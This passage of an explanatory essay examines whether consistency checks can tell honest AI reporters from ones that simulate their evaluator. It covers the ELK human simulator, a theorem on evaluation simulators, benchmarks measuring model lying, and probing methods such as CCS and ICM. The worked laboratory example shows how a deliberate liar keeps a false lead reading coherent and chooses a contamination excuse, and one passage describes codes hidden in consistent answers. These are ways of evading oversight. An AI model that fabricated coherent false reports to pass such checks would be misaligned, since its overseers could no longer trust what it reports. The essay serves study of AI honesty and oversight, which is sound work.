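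The human simulator answers as a person would after watching each predicted video. When the diamond looks safe, that person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. Over many cases, the simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no such correlation. An examiner who knows that the two have separate causes could notice that the simulator reports them together too rarely.

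The pattern arises because this simulator combines two belief states, taking its videos from the predictor and its explanations from the human. In the software example, the simulator used the evaluator's beliefs throughout, including for the outage, so it didn't produce this pattern.

Once developers penalise these patterns, a dishonest reporter has to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply", as the 2021 report puts it. In the method Christiano and colleagues sketch, the reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for pairs of events that will show a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to counteract that correlation while keeping its predictions about the video the same. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument far from conclusive,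 and they leave open whether some check would make cheating much harder than honesty.

### A theorem about training for honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables stand for facts about the world, decision variables for the agent's choices, and utility variables for its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. The other arrows show which variables influence which.

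In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine is a latent fact that influences these measurements but isn't in the reports. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the system's answer. It has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't observe the sunshine and so can't directly reward the system for being right about it.

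The paper separates truthfulness from honesty:

- An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y.
- An answer is honest if y is the value the agent considers most probable, given its own model of the world and what it has observed.

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful, because the referee lacked information. A referee who overrules a correct call because they wrongly believe the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest but mistaken, in this case because they have a false model of the world. When neither problem exists, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, its best guesses are always correct above some level of capability.

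The paper defines an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for each change in circumstances, such as a wind gauge jamming so that it always shows no wind. An agent is capable in the strict sense used here, or "robustly capable", over a range of circumstances if the policy it supplies for each one earns the highest possible expected reward.

A separate variable represents the evaluator's best guess about the correct answer. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches this guess and 0 if it doesn't.

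Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so the best policy is to give the evaluator's most likely verdict. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent this capable must also have an accurate model of the world. When the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the agent therefore gives a different answer from the one its world model supports. In the software example, the evaluator's likely verdict is that there is no fault, so an agent that reports one loses reward.

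Random slips don't have this effect. If an evaluator presses the wrong button one time in ten, the truth is still the best prediction of the verdict, so honest answers still earn the most approval.

Theorem 5.2 assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Throughout training, the same answers satisfy both goals. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere therefore earns full reward in training and is robustly capable there. If the training strategy can produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it can produce this one. Outside training, the agent repeats the evaluator's errors. For example, a model might learn to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct.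 Nobody could tell from the labels whether it has learned to predict which code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem depends on the assumption that training can produce any of the equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call this indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the proof mainly shows that the simulator is among the agents that reward doesn't distinguish. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions more readily than others, and the theorem wouldn't apply if a developer could show that a method reliably produces honest reporters. In their abstract, the researchers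 state a broader result than the theorem, that no strategy depending only on behaviour is certain to produce honesty.

The other assumptions matter less for consistency checks. The developers and the agent share a set of variables, and the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the agent replies with a single best guess instead of a probability. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the answer can affect the world only through the reward, which excludes cases like the forecast that causes a bank run. The theorem covers only agents that behave exactly optimally, which no real model does, so it is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes a model.

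### Does rewarding consistency escape the theorem?

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss rewards for consistency, so the answer has to be inferred from their proofs. It appears to be no, with some qualifications.

Suppose developers ask several related questions at once and add a bonus for answers that obey the rules of logic. In the setting of Theorem 5.2, the evaluator is always right during training, so the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers there and receive the same bonus. The bonus excludes agents that contradict themselves, but it excludes neither of these. If training does not favour one over the other, the original argument still applies.

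Consistency checks don't need labels, so developers can also run them on hard questions outside the labelled data. A simulator of the actual evaluator might fail them, since people's mistakes on hard questions often contradict one another, but a simulator of the idealised evaluator would pass. The checks could rule it out only if the answers to the hard questions followed logically from answers the evaluator gets right. In the software example they don't, because the clean test run is compatible with both a fault and no fault.

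If the evaluator's mistakes are consistent with one another, the bonus does not change the result of Theorem 5.1, and every optimal agent still repeats the mistakes. If they contradict one another, a large enough bonus makes exact copying a poor strategy, so the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. The best policy is then to give the coherent answers closest to the evaluator's verdicts. As with the raters in the pumping-station example, this policy recovers the truth when the mistakes are scattered and fails when they share a cause.

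The bonus could even count against an honest agent, because one that is honest by the paper's definition would contradict itself in the lottery example unless developers asked it for probabilities.

### Do models adapt to their evaluators?

These arguments concern what a reward favours, and real training could turn out differently. In 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness, which is early evidence that models do shift towards what the reward favours. But the experiments don't show that the models simulated an evaluator, because a model can learn to write plausible-looking programs without representing anyone who will judge them.

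In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to vary its answers according to a description of its evaluator, which they intended as a remedy for poor feedback. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. When the model is in use, the developer describes an ideal evaluator instead and hopes the model will answer accordingly.

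In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. When s was above 1, agreeing with a mistaken user earned a higher reward than correcting them. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen, for a completely unsuggestible evaluator. They trained nine copies in each condition from different random starting points. The table shows averages with standard deviations.

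| Condition | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
| Random labels | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| Correct labels | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

The spread in the last row is large because six of the nine runs learned to follow the label closely, while the other three remained about as sycophantic as before. When the researchers varied the label at test time, models trained with correct labels accepted more wrong answers as the described evaluator became more permissive.

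In the other experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant and labelled each prompt with the slant. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 49.4% with random ones. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative because the grader was another AI model, from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples.

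The arithmetic result is some evidence that a model can learn how answers depend on who is judging and extend the pattern to a stricter judge, as an evaluation simulator must. The models did best with a label outside the training range, which is also mildly encouraging for the idea of extrapolating to better evaluators. But a strict judge of one-digit addition always knows the correct answer. The experiment includes no latent fact on which reporting the truth and simulating a strict judge would differ, so it can't show which of the two a model is doing when it follows the label.

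### When the idealised evaluator is right

On many questions, a good enough idealised evaluator would believe the truth, so simulating one is harmless. For example, an idealised evaluator with a calculator always gets multiplication right, and a model that simulates one is as useful on these questions as an honest reporter.

What matters is whether the evaluator's evidence is sufficient. Friedl and colleagues define when an agent is in a position to guess a fact: its observations must single out one value, and that value must almost always be correct. Applied to the evaluator, the same condition describes when an idealised evaluator can be relied on. In the software example, more evidence changes the simulator's answers step by step:

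| What the evaluator knows | Chance of a fault | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 5% | 4.9% |
| The tests never ran the relevant code | 20% | 13.6% |
| All the evidence the model has | 95% | 57.1% |

An honest reporter could volunteer the missing evidence, and an evaluator able to confirm it would move down the table. Better reasoning alone wouldn't move the evaluator, because 5% was already the right conclusion from the test results. The simulator is coherent in every row, so its consistency score doesn't indicate which row it is in.

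The Alignment Research Center uses "human simulator" to mean something already very capable, the limit of a process in which AI systems help people train better AI systems, which help people in turn. It conceded that a strong enough simulator might answer every question correctly, but thought that anyone relying on this would need a new argument to show it.

Accuracy on ordinary questions is also a poor guide to the reporter's reliability when another system searches for plans that look good. If the vault's planner chooses actions based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter is a human simulator, undetectable tampering scores as well as real protection. The search can lead to the cases where the evidence is misleading, even if such cases are otherwise rare.

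### Do simplicity and computing cost favour honesty?

The theorem's assumption of indifference would fail if training favoured honest reporters strongly enough. There is some reason to hope for this, because neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. Harris and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's answers, corrected some of the weaker model's errors but learned others. They suggest that models are more likely to copy an error that a simple rule describes, such as always agreeing with the user.

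Christiano and colleagues examined whether the honest reporter is the simpler of the two. For a large enough predictor, simulating the human is simpler, even though the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think and the direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents each human concept. The human model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translation can grow longer without any obvious limit. For example, a predictor might represent a room as atoms or physical fields, and calculating the number of people in the room from that representation may take a very complicated function.

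The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, illustrates this. In the example, the predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is the shorter program once the objects are large enough.

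The simulator may have a further advantage in language models. To predict human text, a model must already have learned a great deal about how people judge things, and a simulator can reuse that knowledge with little overhead. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse is likely, though their argument doesn't depend on it.

Penalising computing time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to reason through the human's whole model to answer a single question. A penalty on slow answers might therefore favour honesty. It fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating the human's reasoning is quick, or if the predictor is so large that looking things up is slow. But Christiano and colleagues thought this objection left much more hope than those they had raised against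 earlier strategies, and they couldn't rule out a set of training questions that would make the penalty work.

They also tried penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its forecast. A direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has predicted it, whereas a human simulator usually needs the finished video. But sometimes what people will believe is settled before the facts are. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe would then answer sooner than a direct translator.

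Consistency checks could favour honesty by making dishonesty take more work. If examiners compare answers across randomly chosen cases, a dishonest reporter has to consider many cases it may never face, while an honest one only has to answer the question it is given. This is probably the best argument for including such checks in training, and it holds even if they miss some simulators. Its weakness is that the extra work depends mainly on the human's model, so most of the work of appearing consistent might stay fixed as the predictor grows, while honest translation takes more work.

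Another hope is that honesty learned early will last. Several prize entries proposed training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, starting with one simple enough that direct translation is the easiest method. After each small improvement in the predictor, an honest reporter would need only a small change to stay honest, but a large one to become a simulator. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. To stay honest, the reporter would then need a second translator, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier. The reporter might end up honest about some things while simulating the evaluator on others.

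All of these arguments concern imagined predictors, and none includes measurements of a real model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that training would probably have to use information beyond a reporter's answers, since many different reporters can answer equally well. They were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor's variables are related in the right way, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for explanations that a person would accept. They said they didn't yet know how to define such a reason precisely.

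## How a false position stays consistent under questioning

The evaluation simulator in the software example repeated a falsehood that the evaluator already believed. A model can also maintain a falsehood about which the evaluator has no opinion, as long as nothing the evaluator knows contradicts it. The result is a consistent false position, a set of answers that contains falsehoods but no contradiction. Seven of the eight consistent answer sheets for the pumping station were consistent false positions.

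### Sincere mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

A model may take a false position because it is mistaken. If the gauge in the pumping station's tank is stuck, a model that relies on it will believe the tank is full and honestly say so. Another model might know the tank isn't full but say that it is because the evaluator rewards good news. If both reason correctly from "the tank is full", they give the same ten answers. A consistency check uses only the answers, so both models get the same score.

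*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two cases. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. The researchers give a model a task that creates a reason to misstate a fact, then ask about that fact three times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They classify a statement that contradicts this belief as a lie and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy.

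Ten well-known models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. In a wider set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The method works because the models tended to answer truthfully without pressure to lie. If a model gave the same false answer in the neutral conversation and under pressure, the benchmark would classify it as honest but mistaken. An approval-seeking model has a reason to do this whenever it expects the evaluator to grade the neutral answer too.

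### A false laboratory result

Someone who tells a lie and expects questions has to change everything that follows from it. Suppose a model runs a water-testing laboratory. A sample of tap water contains 14 micrograms of lead per litre, above the legal limit of 10, but the model reports 6. The instrument reads 50 for each microgram per litre, and the month's other three samples contained 4, 5 and 5 micrograms per litre.

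| Record | True value | Value implied by the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, micrograms per litre | 14 | 6 |
| Within the limit of 10? | No | Yes |
| Instrument reading | 700 | 300 |
| Reading after diluting the sample by half | 350 | 150 |
| Reading after adding 10 micrograms per litre as a control | 1,200 | 800 |
| Total lead in the 2-litre bottle, micrograms | 28 | 12 |
| Average of the month's four samples | 7 | 5 |
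| Does the laboratory need to repeat the test? | Yes | No |

The false column satisfies every rule that the true column does. In both, dilution halves the reading and the control raises it by 500.

An honest model could produce the same false column. If a technician had swapped the labels on two bottles, the model would have measured cleaner water, and 300 would be a real reading. A model that saw 700 and invented the rest would give identical answers. More questions about the table wouldn't help an examiner tell the two apart, but checking the instrument's automatic log would, because it would show 300 for the honest model and 700 for the dishonest one.

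Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to do this, so that learning a fact changes every answer that depends on it. In one of their examples, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and must therefore reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The example fact is false, because Japan still has an emperor, but their consistency score works on it just as well because it is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. They would combine the score with ordinary training on known answers, which helps only where such answers exist.

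A deliberate liar can also choose which facts to change. Suppose the examiner obtains the log and sees the reading of 700. The model could claim that the instrument gives 117 per microgram, not 50, which turns 700 back into 6. But the same factor would cut the month's other results to about 2 each, contradicting reports the model already filed. A safer lie is that someone contaminated this one bottle after it reached the laboratory, because that explains the reading without changing any other result.

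### How many questions can a falsehood survive?

Suppose each follow-up question has an independent 5% chance of bringing up a fact that the questioner knows and that contradicts the false report. The probability that n questions bring up no such fact is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 questions and 8% for 50. If no question can bring up such a fact, no number of questions will expose the report.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but 50 questions about one instrument may all depend on the same fact, which makes them closer to one test than to 50. It also assumes that every question has the same fixed chance of exposing a false report. A skilled investigator would ask about things close to what she already knows, and if each question had a 30% chance of exposing a false report, only 3% of false reports would survive ten questions. The model can also adapt, by saying that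 it doesn't remember or by changing its story once it learns what the questioner knows, as with the contaminated bottle. The questioner has to notice the conflict and reject the excuse, and the model has to avoid contradicting its own earlier inventions.

The calculation is the same whether or not the falsehood is deliberate. A questioner can also expose a sincere mistake when it conflicts with a fact they know. But a capable model that is trying to be accurate will already have corrected the mistakes that conflict with what it knows. If it knows everything the questioner knows, the questioner can't refute the mistakes that remain. Sincere and deliberate falsehoods are therefore both likely to survive where the questioner has little evidence.

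### Facts that observation doesn't settle

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers would help most. When it judged the entries, the Center discussed the many questions people are unsure about. On those, the reporter could answer arbitrarily and use the pattern of answers as a code that the second system reads. Some entrants added consistency rules to stop the reporter from making up each answer separately.

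The judges replied that consistency rules barely constrain some facts. In the vault example, events on the far side of the moon have no connection to anything else that people would ask about, so the reporter can give any answer about them without contradicting itself. Developers could fix this extreme case by asking only relevant questions.

Tampering is harder to deal with because it is relevant. Once people suspect that someone has interfered with the camera, the video no longer settles what is in the room. It may fit many accounts of whether the diamond is still there and, if not, who took it and when. It may not even settle whether any tampering took place. A reporter could pick one account that fits and answer every question from it. The contamination story has the same effect in the laboratory. If someone may have added lead to the bottle, a reading of 700 is compatible with any amount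 of lead in the tap water from 0 to 14.

One objection to consistency checks is that a model could hide a code inside a consistent story. The Alignment Research Center was less confident in this objection than in simpler ones because hiding the code may take too much computation, and the center gave prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated. An approval-seeking model has an easier task because it needs only one convenient story and doesn't have to hide a message in it.

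### Beliefs that researchers implanted

The theory predicts that a model can defend a falsehood across many related questions, and more easily if the falsehood has few consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false beliefs in a model. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including its implications. They used one model to turn this description into tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then trained another, Llama 3.3 70B, on them. One implanted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F.

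The false beliefs affected answers to questions that never mentioned them. The researchers asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and about a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The trained models usually answered as if the false fact were true. They mostly kept to it when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept to it through four rounds of debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of extra thinking made almost no difference.

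A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Less outlandish claims, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, held up much better. This fits the idea that a falsehood is easier to maintain when less depends on it. But the model had also read far more text that contradicted the false law of gravity, which could explain the difference too.

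Slocum and colleagues also tried to instil the same falsehoods with instructions at the start of the conversation, leaving the model's underlying knowledge unchanged. These models used the false facts in practical tasks and indirect questions about as readily as the trained ones did, but often gave them up when challenged. This suggests that a superficially adopted falsehood holds up less well under questioning than a sincere belief, which is encouraging for examiners. But the instructions were written to persuade the models that the facts were true. The models had no incentive to keep up a pretence, so the result doesn't show how well a model would defend a lie that earned it a reward.

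### Wrong answers that models repeat

Models also repeat falsehoods that nobody set out to implant. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model trained to predict human text can learn to repeat such misconceptions because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and rewording the questions didn't change the scores much. Larger models generally did worse, although Ren and colleagues note that later generations reversed this trend.

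In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 16 times and called a wrong answer self-consistent if it meant the same thing every time. Across nine models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A standard method that looks for disagreement between attempts was useless for detecting self-consistent errors, almost by definition. The finding about size matters more because it suggests that as models improve, they stop making the mistakes that an examiner could have caught by asking again.

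In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They rephrased the questions, translated them, reordered the options, added irrelevant text and made other changes, then scored how closely the answers agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

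Consistency was still informative in this experiment. Only 5.8% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the rest. But most errors were in the high-agreement group because it contained nearly 90% of all the answers. Someone who accepted only high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate by about a third but kept most of the mistakes. Requiring perfect agreement would have removed few of the remaining mistakes.

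A repeated error is often weak evidence of a false belief. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that process mortgage applications, gave models the same problem with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on one set if it had made an error on the other than if it had answered correctly, and for GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8. The paper concludes that most of the errors come from false beliefs, but differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same pattern. If a model guessed wrongly half the time on the hardest tenth of the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, the ratio would be about 12, even though the model had no fixed view on any of them.

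A model may also repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to what the answer says. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a model now well behind the best, on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the options showed that part of this agreement came from their order in the list.

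Training after the initial text-prediction stage may make errors more repeatable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that 68.4% of the confident errors in models with this later training were identical across repeated attempts. A measure of disagreement detected errors fairly well in models without the later training, but hardly better than chance in models with it. These results don't show that the models were seeking approval. The later training has many parts, and Tan and colleagues list common misconceptions in the training text as another possible cause of repeated errors.

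Most of these studies repeat the same question in some form, which is an easier test than asking different questions whose answers are logically connected. A model that always says the tank is full might still answer yes to "Is there room for another thousand litres?" The implanted-belief experiments above come closest to showing a false position that stays consistent when the model is questioned about its implications, but those beliefs were sincere as far as anyone could tell. Nobody has yet shown a model defending a claim it knows is false as well under such broad questioning.

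### Coherent moral outlooks

Value judgements raise the same problem and are harder to check, because there is no instrument log to consult. One person might judge every act by the total happiness it produces, while another holds that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences. Each can answer a long series of moral questions without contradicting themselves, even though they disagree on many of the answers.

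The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a tyrant who wants above all to make others suffer and makes no logical or factual mistakes. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on their values, accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, though she adds that he would be far stranger than any real human tyrant. Philosophers who find her conclusion unacceptable have to explain what is wrong with him without appealing to inconsistency.

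Defenders of reflective equilibrium have a reply. In this method, which John Rawls developed for ethics, people adjust their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgements must first be considered ones, made in circumstances suited to moral thinking. Baumberger and Brun also require that enough of the final commitments be credible independently of how well they fit together. Caligula's enthusiasm for torture would presumably fail that requirement. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the credibility of particular judgements, which a consistency check doesn't measure.

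A tyrant with fully consistent views may also be unusual in practice. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* describes fully worked-out, coherent ethical positions as rare and shoddy ones as much more typical. Careful questioning would therefore probably catch a real tyrant in a contradiction, but a capable model could keep its moral answers consistent for much longer than a person could.

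## What happens when consistency is used to search for truth in a model

The checks described so far score answers that a model has already given. Some researchers use the same rules to search inside a model, or through all the labels it could assign, for the set of answers that fits together best, and hope that this set is the true one. Running these searches on questions with known answers is the most direct test of whether consistency singles out truth.

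### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early and influential method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The method is meant to find knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false. It therefore uses the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text, instead of its output.

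The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activations for the two texts differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

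They then train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p⁺ for the text ending in "Yes" and p⁻ for the text ending in "No". The training uses no correct answers. It minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

- consistency loss: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is the squared error on a negation check. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss penalises indecision. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. One that outputs 0.5 for both has losses of 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and read anything above 0.5 as "yes". The first probe's average is 0.85, so its answer is "yes".

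Neither loss indicates which end of the scale means "true". A probe that detects falsehood fits them as well as one that detects truth, so Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one. (They also sketched a way to settle this without labels, using compound questions joined by "and".)

They argued for the method on the grounds that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. If they are right, a probe that is confident and consistent across hundreds of questions has probably found the truth.

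In the first tests, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance the two possible answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS seemed to recover knowledge that the model's output no longer reflected.

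### Every yes-or-no feature fits the losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also have the consistency structure Burns and colleagues relied on.

A probe can reach the lowest possible total loss with any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as assigning 1 if the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's averaged answer to each question is then h. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and only one of them gives the correct answer every time.

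A second theorem covers real probes, which output fractions. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a contrast pair, subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues had no reason to want this bias, so they corrected it, and with their version the flipped outputs have the same total loss as the originals. By flipping the outputs on some questions and not others, anyone can turn a probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers at the same loss.

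The theorems don't show that training will find an arbitrary feature. The probe is a simple formula and may be unable to compute most of the rules. In practice it tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations. That feature could be truth, but the losses give no reason to expect it to be.

### A probe that finds Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS would find by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and asking whether each review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, instead identified the added word perfectly.

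Nobody would add those words to a real dataset, but real prompts often include someone's opinion. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the review itself. Two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, did the same. With an instruction-tuned model, which has had extra training to follow requests, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

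Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the final word of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than an opinion.

That explanation doesn't fit their third experiment, in which Alice never gives a view on the question being tested. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic. She is right except when the topic is a company, which she mislabels because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means usually gave the correct topic, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned model. So a probe can learn to predict what a described person would say, but it doesn't always.

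The evaluator's opinion is the same kind of feature as Alice's. An evaluator who thinks the answer is "yes" also thinks it isn't "no", so a probe that tracked this opinion would have a low loss. In the software example, the model was 95% confident of a fault and the evaluator 5%. Both pairs of probabilities sum to 1, and both have a confidence loss of 0.05² = 0.0025, so CCS can't distinguish between them. On whether there would be an outage, the model's answer was 57.1% and the evaluator's 4.9%, which give confidence losses of 0.184 and 0.002. The evaluator's view has the lower loss because the evaluator, knowing less, is more certain.

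Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency rules would help. They expect powerful models to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs will also satisfy the added rules. Collin Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if there were only a few, researchers would need evidence other than consistency to choose among them, because all of them would be consistent.

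The consistency loss also probably didn't contribute much to the original results. Most of the accuracy probably came from the contrast pairs. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Scott Emmons calculated from the 2022 data that PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), tries to meet this criticism by requiring more than logical consistency. It comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiments in which RLHF taught models to mislead people.)

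ICM works with labels instead of activations. It starts from a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, and a list of claims that nobody has labelled. It then searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn and shows the model all the others as worked examples. It takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label, then adds these up over all claims. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as two different answers to the same problem both being marked true. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

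Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these are hard to predict because they approve of honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other. The other two favour either honesty or dishonesty in both pairs, and neither contains a contradiction. The set favouring honesty scores higher only because the pretrained model has learned what people mean by "harmless".

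Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long for thousands of claims, so the algorithm improves one set step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the current labels.
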